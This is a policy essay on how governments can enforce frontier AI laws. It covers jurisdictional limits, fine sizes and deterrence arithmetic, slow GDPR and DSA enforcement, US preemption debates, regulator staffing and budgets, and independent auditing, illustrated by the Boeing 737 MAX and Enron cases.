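The EU has mainly the customers of frontier developers rather than the developers themselves. The Commission could close the European market to a model, which would be a serious threat to a developer with many users there, but it could not stop that developer from training its next model in Texas. Developers from outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, according to The Next Web. This gives officials someone to send an order to, but the representative probably can't shut down a model.

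Italy's data-protection authority has run into this limit twice. In March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks while it made changes. Users in other countries kept their access. In January 2025 the authority issued a similar order against the Chinese developer DeepSeek. DeepSeek had told the authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Its app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone could still download the model's weights, which the company had published.

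The United States can reach further, because developers in many countries depend on American chips. In November 2026 the export bureau, BIS (2026), issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for such chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. American officials can therefore obstruct a Chinese developer's training run in a third country by pressuring the data centre's owner. They would have much less influence over a run in China on Chinese chips.

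### Whether the company can obey

An order also fails if the company cannot carry it out precisely. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones, so a ban meant for some of its customers applied to all of them.

*Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes one useful control, a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI built it for its own operations, and stopping an internal job is simpler than withdrawing a model that customers have built into their products.

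A legislature could require large developers to install controls in advance and show officials every year that they can stop a training run, cut off a single country or group of users, disable one dangerous ability, and move customers to an older model. Officials could then write a narrow order and expect the company to follow it.

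## Setting penalties and making sure they are imposed

A developer that can obey an order may still refuse if refusing is cheaper. Whether it is cheaper depends on the size of the penalty and the chance that anyone will impose it. Legislators argue mostly about the size. Ireland's privacy regulator polices most large technology companies in Europe. It has had the power to impose enormous fines since 2018 but has collected very little.

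### What a fine has to exceed

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard reasoning in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968). Let p be the probability that a regulator catches and punishes a company, F the fine, and G what the company gains from the breach. A company that cares only about money will obey the rule if

pF > G.

Suppose a developer that earns $50 billion a year could gain $500 million by skipping a required safety measure and releasing a model early. That revenue is roughly the annualized figure that The Wall Street Journal reported for OpenAI at the end of November 2026. New York's RAISE Act caps the penalty for a first violation at $1 million, so the developer would come out $499 million ahead even if it were certain to be punished. The EU's cap of 3% of turnover would be about $1.5 billion, so the breach would lose money on average if the chance of the maximum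 fine exceeded one in three.

| Law | Maximum penalty | How long the developer takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 11 days |
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 10 minutes |
| New York, RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 10 minutes |
| New York, RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | 32 minutes |
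| New York, RAISE Act, missing or false disclosure statement | $1,000 a day | Less than a second |

The state penalties could add up. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the state laws do not clearly limit the daily penalty for a continuing violation, so an attorney general might count several violations at once. But to reach $500 million, California would have to prove 500 violations and New York 168, and a judge might treat a decision to skip a test as a single violation. Drafters should specify how to count violations, such as by day, by model or by false statement.

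Delay weakens even a large fine, because the company can invest the money in the meantime. If it earns 10% a year, a $1.5 billion fine due in six years costs it about $850 million in today's money. The chance of punishment then has to exceed 59% for the fine to deter the breach. Charging interest from the date of the breach would remove this advantage.

The EU's percentage also applies to turnover in the preceding financial year, while annualized revenue projects a company's recent sales over a full year. A fast-growing developer's annualized revenue might reach $50 billion soon after a year in which it took in $15 billion. Its fine would be capped at $450 million, so the $500 million breach would be profitable even if the maximum fine were certain. If the relevant year is the one before the decision, as in EU competition law, a slow case could raise the cap again. Drafters of AI laws could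 borrow from American criminal law, which lets courts fine an offender up to twice the gain from the crime, but it would be hard to prove what a company gained by releasing a model three weeks early.

Governments cannot rely on very large fines to make up for having few inspectors, although Becker's condition seems to allow it. Officials and judges hesitate to ruin a company over a modest breach, so increasing the fine F may reduce the probability p that it is imposed. A company also cannot pay more than it owns. The damage from a catastrophe could exceed any developer's assets, and the threat of a fine afterwards would not further deter owners who already fear bankruptcy. Penalties for AI developers therefore have to apply mainly to skipped precautions and false reports, before anyone is hurt.

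### Starting low and climbing

Few regulators begin with the maximum penalty. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that regulators should start with persuasion and turn to harsher measures only if a company fails to respond. Their pyramid of sanctions has persuasion and warning letters at the base, followed by civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of a licence and, at the top, permanent loss of the licence. Most cases should end near the base because companies know that harsher sanctions could follow, and the regulator should be friendly again once a company starts to comply. Regulators need both persuasion and punishment because well-meaning companies become defensive if they are punished from the start, and others learn to ignore a regulator that never punishes.

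The EU's powers over AI roughly follow this pattern. Christoph describes requests for information, evaluations and corrective measures as steps designed to escalate, all backed by fines. California's attorney general has few options between sending a letter and filing a lawsuit, and the penalty for each violation is at most ten minutes of a large developer's revenue. New York's penalties increase from $1 million to $3 million, but this is an escalation in form only.

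The approach assumes that the regulator and the company will deal with each other many times, but with AI the first breach could cause a disaster. For the most dangerous conduct, such as releasing a model without a required test, the regulator should start with something much stronger than persuasion. The approach also requires the regulator to distinguish compliance from a show of compliance. Volkswagen gave officials technical explanations for more than a year while they were still trying to persuade it to comply.

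The most severe sanction must also be credible. A regulator may be unwilling to shut down a model that hospitals and banks rely on, and a developer that knows this can ignore the threat. Drafters can include usable sanctions short of a shutdown, such as a penalty that grows every day, a ban on signing new customers, or a delay to the developer's next release.

### Penalizing people as well as companies

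A fine on a company falls on its shareholders rather than on the executive who decided to skip a test, who may collect a bonus for an early release and leave before the fine arrives. Personal liability gives that executive a reason not to skip it. After the Enron accounting scandal, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires chief executives to certify their companies' financial reports. Those who knowingly certify a false one face up to ten years in prison. In the Volkswagen case, an American judge sentenced Oliver Schmidt, a manager who had misled regulators, to seven years.

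There are good objections to prosecuting individuals. Many people contribute to a decision about a model, and prosecutors may pick whoever signed the form. Before Cruise briefed officials, more than 100 of its employees knew that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian, and it would be hard to say which of them deserved punishment. Staff who fear prosecution may stop writing down their doubts, which would deprive the regulator of its best evidence. Capable people may also refuse to be head of safety if the job carries a risk of prison.

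These objections are much weaker against liability for lying. An executive can avoid that liability by telling the truth, whereas nobody can be sure of avoiding liability for a bad forecast about a model. A statute could require the chief executive to certify the developer's safety reports and punish only statements the executive knew were false. It should also bar the company from reimbursing the executive for the fine.

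Owners can also be personally exposed to penalties. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), which fined the social network X, named Elon Musk as an addressee alongside three companies and treated all four together as the provider of the service. But the fine was not based on the revenues of Musk's other businesses, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025). An owner's other wealth may therefore add little to the penalty.

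### Ireland and the unpaid billions

The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover, compared with the AI Act's 3% for providers of general-purpose models. If a company operates across Europe, the authority in the country of its European headquarters leads the case. Google, Meta and TikTok all chose Dublin, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads the cases against them.

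On 27 November 2018, consumer groups belonging to the federation BEUC complained that Google tricked users into handing over their location data (BEUC, *One year after consumer groups filed a GDPR complaint against Google*, 2019). The Irish regulator opened its own inquiry in early 2020 and ran it alongside the complaints. In *Commercial surveillance by Google. Long delay in GDPR complaints*, BEUC objected that this risked further delay and that the complainants had, in principle, no part in the new inquiry.

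The regulator fined Google €403 million on 21 September 2026, almost eight years after the complaints. According to Fortune's *Google fined €403 million by EU over location data privacy violations* (2026), the inquiry covered conduct between 2018 and February 2020, and Google said it had changed the policies long ago. By 9 November, Google was challenging the fine in court (The Irish Times' *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data*, 2026).

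Google does not have to pay its fine while it challenges it in court. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Fines*, an official table last updated in April 2026, an Irish privacy fine becomes payable only after a court confirms it, and the regulator cannot collect while an appeal is pending. WhatsApp's €225 million fine from August 2021 was still under appeal when the table was updated. Among the large platforms, only Meta had paid a substantial fine, of €17 million; Twitter had paid €450,000. By September the regulator had imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and collected barely €20 million, less than half of one percent, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026).

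A fine costs a company something even before it is paid. Meta's Irish company has set aside €4 billion for data fines, according to The Irish Times' *Meta’s Irish arm sets aside €4bn to deal with data breach fines* (2026), so its accountants evidently expect to pay. *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Ireland's High Court upheld a €530 million fine on TikTok in June 2026 but told the regulator to reconsider its order suspending data transfers to China. That order was the part of the regulator's decision that would have changed what the company does.

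Ireland has imposed eight of the ten largest GDPR fines, as RTÉ's *Ireland remains Europe's top data enforcer* reported, but some were large only because other countries insisted. When national authorities disagree with the lead regulator's draft decision, the European Data Protection Board, on which they all sit, can overrule it. In the WhatsApp case, Ireland proposed a fine of between €30 million and €50 million, and the final fine was €225 million. Ireland proposed no fine for Meta's transfers of data to the United States, but the board overruled it in 2023 and the fine was €1.2 billion, the largest so far.

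Workload explains part of the delay. The Irish regulator received 16,160 new cases in 2025 and concluded 11,734, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026). Small cases are also slow. The regulator took from January 2020 to November 2026 to fine the company behind the dating service Tinder €11 million (Data Protection Commission, 2026), which suggests that the delays were not simply reluctance to act against the richest companies. A regulator that expects an appeal against every fine also has reason to spend years making sure each decision will survive one.

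But workload does not explain why the draft penalties were so low. Critics suspect that Ireland is reluctant to antagonise companies that employ thousands of people there and pay much of its corporation tax. The board's interventions fit that suspicion, but they could also reflect an honest disagreement about the law.

Developers of general-purpose models will not benefit from the same bottleneck, because the European Commission fines them directly. Appealing to the EU's courts does not automatically suspend these fines, and companies usually pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee. The Commission has a different problem, which arose in its case against X.

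### The case against X

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms to limit the risks they create and to open some of their data to researchers. The European Commission enforces it and can fine a platform up to 6% of turnover. The Commission imposed its first DSA fine just under two years after opening proceedings.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 April 2023 | The Commission designates X as a very large platform |
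| 28 August 2023 | X's duties begin |
| 18 December 2023 | The Commission opens proceedings |
| 12 July 2024 | It issues preliminary findings |
| 5 December 2025 | It fines X €120 million |
| 16 February 2026 | X, xAI Holdings and Musk each appeal |
| 15 July 2026 | The Commission approves X's plan to comply |
| 24 September 2026 | The US Justice Department applies to support X in court |

The Commission found that X's paid blue checkmarks deceived users, that its advertising archive was unreliable and that it obstructed researchers. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, explains that X had 60 working days to say how it would fix the checkmarks and 90 to produce a plan for the other two violations, and could face further penalties if the violations continued. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports that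 the Commission approved that plan. This is a real result, and the Commission obtained it while X's appeals were pending.

The US government treated the fine like a trade dispute. In December 2025 it barred five people from entering the country, including Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner it called the "mastermind" of the DSA. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused them of leading "organized efforts to coerce American platforms" into suppressing opinions, DW reported. In late January the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee released the Commission's unpublished decision (Fabbri, 2026, *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*). After the Justice Department joined in, a Commission spokesman told reporters that the EU had a "sovereign right" to make laws like the DSA and that nothing would change in its relations with Washington (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU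 vows to defend its stand against X*).

The threats did not prevent the fine. It is harder to know whether they affected its size, which Bloomberg called lower than expected, or the order in which the Commission took up its cases. The three breaches concerned transparency and were fairly easy to prove. Proceedings over illegal content, which the Commission opened at the same time, were still under way when it imposed the fine.

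A newer investigation concerns Grok, the chatbot built into X, which users had asked to undress people, including children, in photographs. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok. The Commission's investigation had produced no decision by early December 2026, about a year after the images began to spread. Vergnolle asks what Europeans can expect in more disputed cases if the Commission cannot secure consequences in this one, where hardly anyone doubts that the content is illegal.

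If the Commission opened a case against an AI developer in January 2027 and took as long as it did with X, it would impose the fine in December 2028. The developer would probably have replaced the model several times by then. Christoph is more hopeful about the early DSA cases and thinks platforms took the law more seriously once they saw the Commission asking questions and publishing preliminary findings. AI developers may respond the same way, but only while they expect a penalty at the end.

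### Making inaction harder

Legislators can set a deadline for the regulator's decision. A new EU regulation, which applies from April 2027, generally gives the lead privacy authority 15 months to produce a draft decision in a cross-border case and allows up to 12 more in complex ones. With a deadline, officials may rush out a weak decision that a court annuls, and a company may answer questions slowly until time runs out. The deadline should therefore be paused while a company is late with its answers. If the regulator still misses it, the person who complained should be able to ask a court to order a decision.

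Requiring companies to pay a disputed fine into a court account during an appeal would also help. Ireland could do this, and refund the money with interest if the company wins. American drafters have fewer options, because a developer owes nothing until it has had the chance of a jury trial, but they could let the court add interest for the years before the verdict.

Having several enforcers raises the chance that at least one will act. Suppose a breach is worth $500 million to a developer, and a single regulator has a 20% chance of punishing it with a $1.5 billion fine. The expected penalty is $300 million, so the breach is still profitable. If three enforcers each had an independent 20% chance of imposing that fine, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. The expected penalty would then be at least $730 million, more than the developer gains. Real enforcers are less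 independent, since they may share evidence and face the same political pressure, or each may wait for another to go first.

The case over Google's location tracking illustrates what several enforcers can do. Forty US state attorneys general reached a $391.5 million settlement with the company in late 2022, as Privacy Laws & Business' *News in Brief* reported. The somewhat larger Irish fine came nearly four years later. Extra enforcers are less useful when the maximum penalty is very low. If all fifty states each won New York's $3 million maximum from the developer in the example, it would pay $150 million and keep $350 million of its gain.

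Private lawsuits add enforcers whom the government does not control. BEUC's French member, UFC-Que Choisir, sued Google over location tracking before the Irish regulator opened its inquiry. The RAISE Act expressly gives private parties no right to sue under it, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. That is defensible for a law on catastrophic risk, because there may be no victim with a claim until something goes wrong, and US federal courts hear only plaintiffs who have suffered a concrete harm. Developers might also write blander safety reports if the reports could be used as evidence in suits for damages. A narrower right would let people harmed by an incident ask a court to make the developer meet a duty it has plainly missed, such as publishing a framework, but not claim damages.

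Whistleblowers make it more likely that anyone learns of a breach. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, California and Illinois protect employees who report violations and require frontier developers to explain those rights and provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Protection from dismissal may not be enough for someone who could lose valuable shares or a career in a small industry. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants between 10% and 30% of what it collects when sanctions exceed $1 million. A similar share of a $1 million state penalty would be at most $300,000, less than many frontier researchers earn in a year. Low caps on penalties therefore discourage informants as well as failing to deter companies.

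### How many enforcers for one country?

Federal law may soon preempt, or displace, state AI laws, which would reduce the number of enforcers in the United States. For frontier AI, state laws are the only ones that now carry penalties. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

President Trump then tried to block state AI laws without Congress. In a December 2025 executive order, he directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge these laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered onerous. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws and asked for draft legislation to replace them with a national framework. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act remained valid. But a state attorney general now has to consider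 whether a case against a developer will bring a federal lawsuit or cost the state a grant.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft that would bar states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models, but would still let them regulate how people use the models. The FRONTIER Act also has a preemption clause.

The case for one national rule is strongest where state duties differ for no good reason. California, for example, gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, while New York gives them 72 hours. A developer trains one model for the whole country, so the strictest state can in effect set policy for people who cannot vote there. Fifty sets of rules would also burden a new company more than an established one with a large legal department.

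Opponents answer that Congress often preempts more state law than it replaces. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the June draft would turn a floor into "a federal ceiling", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. Carson called state lawmakers a backstop while Congress stalled. That backstop is more valuable now that a president can dismiss the head of a federal regulator at will, because a dismissal could quickly halt enforcement if one federal agency were the only enforcer.

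Congress can write a single rule and let many people enforce it, although both sides tend to treat the number of rules and the number of enforcers as one question. Congress did this for children's online privacy in 1998, when it displaced inconsistent state laws but let state attorneys general sue under the federal law. A state must normally notify the Federal Trade Commission before it sues, and it may not sue a company over a violation while a federal case about that violation is pending. Trahan's office says that state attorneys general would also keep the authority to enforce the new federal standards under the June draft.

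For frontier AI, Congress could make state enforcement a backup to federal enforcement. A state attorney general who had evidence of a violation would notify the federal regulator, which would have perhaps 90 days to open a case or explain in writing why it would not. If the regulator did neither, or its explanation was plainly inadequate, the state could sue in federal court under the federal rule. Courts would deduct any penalty the developer had already paid for the same conduct from the new one.

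Some states would still bring weak cases for publicity, and judges in different regions might read the rule differently until the Supreme Court settled it. A federal regulator could also block the states by opening a case and then not pursuing it, as the children's privacy law would allow. States should therefore regain the right to sue if the regulator has neither settled the case nor taken it to court within, say, a year.

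## Providing money, staff and outside auditors

A state attorney general who takes over a stalled federal case still needs someone who can read a developer's logs. A regulator that runs short of money keeps its legal powers but uses them less. The Congressional Budget Office reported in 2020 that funding for the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, had fallen by a fifth since 2010, after adjusting for inflation. Between 2010 and 2018, the share of individual tax returns it examined fell by 46%, although its legal power to examine them stayed much the same.

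A regulator with too few experts also makes more mistakes in the cases it opens. In the delegation model, a regulator that makes mistakes often enough produces worse results than a fixed rule.

### Staffing the AI Office

Soares reported that the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, of whom only 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on safety. Counts of the safety staff vary slightly. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament the safety unit had more than 40 people, most with technical backgrounds.

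The compliance and safety teams together have about 72 people. In August the office sent requests to more than 30 companies, so it has fewer than two and a half people per company to read the answers, follow up on incidents and write guidance. Staffing may be one reason it had apparently tested no model by early December, since an evaluation would occupy several specialists for weeks.

Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* put the office's funding at €46.5 million in September 2025, less than half of the £100 million that Britain's AI Security Institute started with. The office can spend only part of its funding on general-purpose models because it also promotes AI research and adoption.

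The 2026 amendments to the AI Act expanded the office's work. According to the European Commission, it now enforces the rules for AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model, and for AI systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. The office therefore has to check both whether a chatbot tells users that it is a machine and whether the model behind it could help someone attack a power grid. According to a European Parliament summary, the Commission will give the office "adequate" resources, but that word does not commit the Commission to a specific amount.

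Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* that the Commission planned to hire 53 people for the extra work. By July 2026 it was proposing 38 additional posts, though the two figures may not cover the same jobs. Fortune described the 38 posts as an expansion already under way, but Soares noted that they depended on the EU's 2027 budget. The office gained its new duties before the EU had agreed to fund the staff.

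Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models, more than twice the present 72. Christoph reports that figure but not how it was calculated. Eight think tanks asked for the same number in an open letter, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), which gives no calculation either. Axel Voss, the German member who later criticised the pace of enforcement, argued in European Business Review in December 2024 that the office needed more than 200 people, when it had about 85. These numbers are hard to defend in a budget negotiation without an estimate of the workload.

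National authorities are short of money too. Ireland's Data Protection Commission said in June 2025 that it needed more for its new tasks under the AI Act, Euronews reported.

### The American testing centre

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models for the federal government. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, when the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced the new name. CAISI has no legal power to demand a model, order a fix or fine a company, so it tests what developers agree to show it.

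Its budget for fiscal 2026 was $10 million, according to Almeida (2026), in *NIST Receives $55 Million for AI Safety Standards and Research*. If each employee costs $350,000 a year in pay, benefits and overheads, this budget would cover 28 people and leave almost nothing for computing.

CAISI also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, then replaced Burns with Chris Fall before the hiring process finished, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. Fall resigned in July after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). MeriTalk reported that the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, would run the centre in the meantime. Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, left at about the same time.

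Without legal powers, CAISI can influence a developer mainly by finding faults that the company missed and publishing its findings. Even then, its superiors may control whether it can publish. In June, Senator Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been directed to stop publishing its evaluations (*CAISI Letter*, 2026). A statutory duty to publish would help protect the centre from such an instruction, but more money would not.

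### Where the money comes from

Under annual appropriation, legislators vote on the regulator's budget every year. They can check how it spends the money, but they can also punish it for a single case, as happened to the FTC in 1980. Uncertainty about the budget does damage even when legislators reject proposed cuts. The Trump administration proposed cutting the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) by 43% for fiscal 2026. Almeida reported that Congress refused, but an engineer choosing that spring between a job at NIST's CAISI and one at a developer could not have known it would.

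Industry fees shift the cost of regulation to the companies. New York will charge large developers a share of its AI office's costs, and Illinois has a similar fee. Fees protect a regulator from budget votes only if the statute lets the regulator spend them without a further appropriation.

A regulator funded by fees risks becoming dependent on the companies that pay them. The US Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the savings banks it supervised, and Washington Mutual alone paid between 12% and 15% of its revenue. Banks could also change regulators by changing their legal form, as the mortgage lender Countrywide did in 2007 to move to that office. Senate investigators found that the office's examiners had identified hundreds of serious problems at Washington Mutual over five years, but their superiors took little action. The bank failed in 2008, and Congress voted to abolish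 the office in 2010. An AI regulator funded by fees from five developers would get an average of 20% of its revenue from each, so the statute should make the fee compulsory, calculate it by formula and give developers no way to choose another regulator.

Companies may also ask for something in exchange for the fees they pay. American drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration since 1992, and in return the agency promises to review most applications by set deadlines. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, although the agency disputed their data. The fee law expires every five years, so the industry can renegotiate its terms.

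Funding a regulator with a fixed share of another body's money avoids both the annual vote and the negotiation. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau could draw up to 12% of the Federal Reserve's operating expenses, and the Supreme Court upheld that arrangement in 2024. But in February 2025 the bureau's acting head, Russell Vought, who wanted to shrink it, requested no money for the next quarter. In July Congress cut the cap to 6.5%. A fixed share offers little protection against a hostile head, and since *Slaughter* a president can appoint one at any time.

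A compulsory fee, with a minimum budget written into the statute, would suit frontier AI best. Legislators could set the minimum for several years at a time, require the regulator to spend at least that much on testing and enforcement, and have an auditor check that it did.

### Pay and the revolving door

A regulator with money for staff may still struggle to hire them. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) judged that the AI Office was probably understaffed and its pay uncompetitive. Slow recruitment and pressure to balance nationalities had made it hard to fill even leadership jobs. When enforcement began, the Commission was advertising about 40 contract posts in two of the office's units, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Many contract staff at the Commission have to leave after six years, by which time they know the companies well.

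The British institute's founders freed it from much of the civil service's bureaucracy, and at least two members of the AI Office moved there in 2025, Transformer reported. In the United States, the general federal pay scale stops just below $200,000, far less than a senior researcher can earn at a frontier developer. Congress has exempted financial regulators from that scale and could do the same for an AI regulator. Even then, the agency could not offer shares as a developer can, so it would have to attract people with work they cannot do elsewhere, such as comparing the unreleased models of rival companies.

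The obvious recruits come from the developers, and many will want to go back. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. More reassuringly, Ed deHaan and colleagues found that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later joined law firms had generally been tougher in enforcement, perhaps because a strong record impressed employers.

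Conflict-of-interest rules can cover serving officials. A ban on joining a supervised developer after they leave is harder to design, because a two-year ban covering all five leading companies would exclude a specialist from much of the field. That might deter the people the regulator most needs to hire, so it could instead set a shorter waiting period, perhaps six months, and pay departing officials during it.

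### A budget for five developers

Suppose a regulator supervises five developers that each release four significant models a year, 20 in total. Suppose also that each employee costs $350,000 a year in total and has 40 weeks for casework after holidays and training. If each model needs six testers for eight weeks, testing takes 960 person-weeks a year, or 24 employees. The sizes of this team and the others are guesses, but a legislator can change any of them and redo the calculation.

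| Item | Assumption | Staff | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Six people follow each developer all year | 30 | $10.5 million |
| Model tests | Six people for eight weeks per model | 24 | $8.4 million |
| Investigations | Two open at any time, eight people on each | 16 | $5.6 million |
| Designing new tests | One permanent team | 16 | $5.6 million |
| Rules, security and administration | Shared by all the teams | 28 | $9.8 million |
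| Computing | $500,000 per model | | $10 million |
| Outside experts | $250,000 per model | | $5 million |
| Secure premises and equipment | Fixed cost | | $5 million |
| Total | | 114 | $59.9 million |

If the developers shared the cost equally, each would pay about $12 million a year. The developer in the earlier examples, with $50 billion in annual revenue, takes in that much in about two hours.

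The total depends most on how often developers release models. If each developer released eight models a year, the regulator would need 138 people and $83 million. It could save money by fully testing only models that differ substantially from their predecessors. If each employee cost $500,000, the original budget would rise to $77 million.

By this estimate, even if Congress gave CAISI the legal powers to supervise five developers, it would have about a sixth of the money it needs. The AI Office has 72 people, well short of the estimate's 114, and deals with far more than five companies. Pour Demain's figure of 160 therefore looks modest.

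### Handing the checking to private parties

Legislators who don't want to build such an agency usually require companies to hire outside auditors. This can bring in skilled people quickly, but an auditor who reports a violation may lose the client. An auditor's reports therefore depend heavily on who chooses, pays and can dismiss the auditor.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's regulator to change this system for a random half of about 470 factories. Auditors were assigned to these factories at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. The study, published in 2013, found that these auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit,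 and that the factories then reduced their pollution.

The researchers made several changes at once, so the result does not show which mattered most. Smoke is also easier to measure than the quality of a developer's safety work. That probably strengthens the case for auditor independence in AI, because vaguer standards give a friendly auditor more room to be lenient.

### Boeing's own inspectors

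American aviation regulators went further and let manufacturers' own employees do the checking. For decades the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) appointed individual engineers at manufacturers to act on its behalf. Under a system introduced in 2009, Boeing itself ran a unit of such employees. The company chose the unit's members, paid them and controlled their careers. The unit had about 1,500 people, and an FAA office of about 45 oversaw it.

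The FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year to do all the work itself instead of delegating some of it.

On the 737 MAX, Boeing installed software called MCAS that pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor showed it was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time, and in 2016 Boeing gave it much more power to move the tail at low speeds. Faulty readings triggered it repeatedly on two flights, which crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing a total of 346 people.

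In October 2019, an international panel of aviation authorities found that the FAA had known too little about MCAS, the flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX, to assess it independently. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported that by late 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the plane's 91 certification plans to Boeing. In September 2020, a House committee blamed the plane's two fatal crashes on Boeing's faulty technical assumptions and secrecy, and on "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The committee also published a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf, in which 39% of those who replied said they had perceived undue pressure.

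Even after the crashes, a committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was sound and should be improved, not abolished. In January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided how much training airline pilots would need. The officials in that group worked for the government, but they still got the answer wrong because they relied on what Boeing told them.

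Congress reformed the system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each member of a manufacturer's unit, and managers who interfere with members' work face civil penalties. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. The FAA must also review the assumptions about human behaviour behind a critical new feature before delegating the final checks.

But the manufacturer still pays the inspectors. An expert panel created by the reform reported in 2024 that Boeing's reorganised unit left room for retaliation, particularly over salaries and the order of furloughs. Legislators who let an AI developer's employees certify its models would have the same problem. They would also need enough officials to notice when a small change to a model, like the change to MCAS, made an earlier assessment obsolete.

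### Inspecting the auditors after Enron

The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for services other than the audit. When one of Andersen's experts objected to Enron's accounting, Enron complained and Andersen took the expert off the account. Audit firms reviewed one another at the time, and Andersen announced a clean review from Deloitte a month after Enron went bankrupt.

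Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, companies still pay their auditors, but a committee of independent directors, rather than management, hires and supervises them. Auditors may not sell most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which writes auditing standards, inspects the largest audit firms every year and can fine or bar auditors. Compulsory fees, mainly on listed companies, fund the board.

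PCAOB inspections seem to improve audits. Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors outside the United States, where some governments had kept the board's inspectors out. Auditors whom the board could inspect were more likely to warn that a company might fail and to report weak financial controls. Still, 46% of the audits reviewed in the PCAOB's 2023 inspections lacked enough evidence for the auditor's opinion, though inspectors deliberately pick risky audits.

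A body that inspects auditors can itself be compromised. KPMG, one of the largest audit firms, hired people from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) and used leaked lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which appoints the board's members and approves its budget, fined KPMG $50 million in 2019. The commission's political leadership also replaced the board's chair in 2021 and 2025, each time after the White House changed party.

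### Illinois's audits

In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York do not require them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a large developer to hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor must have access to technical expertise in frontier AI safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the audit's result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to review them on site and may restrict note-taking.

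| System | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | Who can dismiss the checker | Who inspects the checker's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing's unit before the 2020 reform | Boeing | Boeing | Boeing | A small FAA office |
| Company audits since 2002 | Independent directors | The company | Independent directors | PCAOB |
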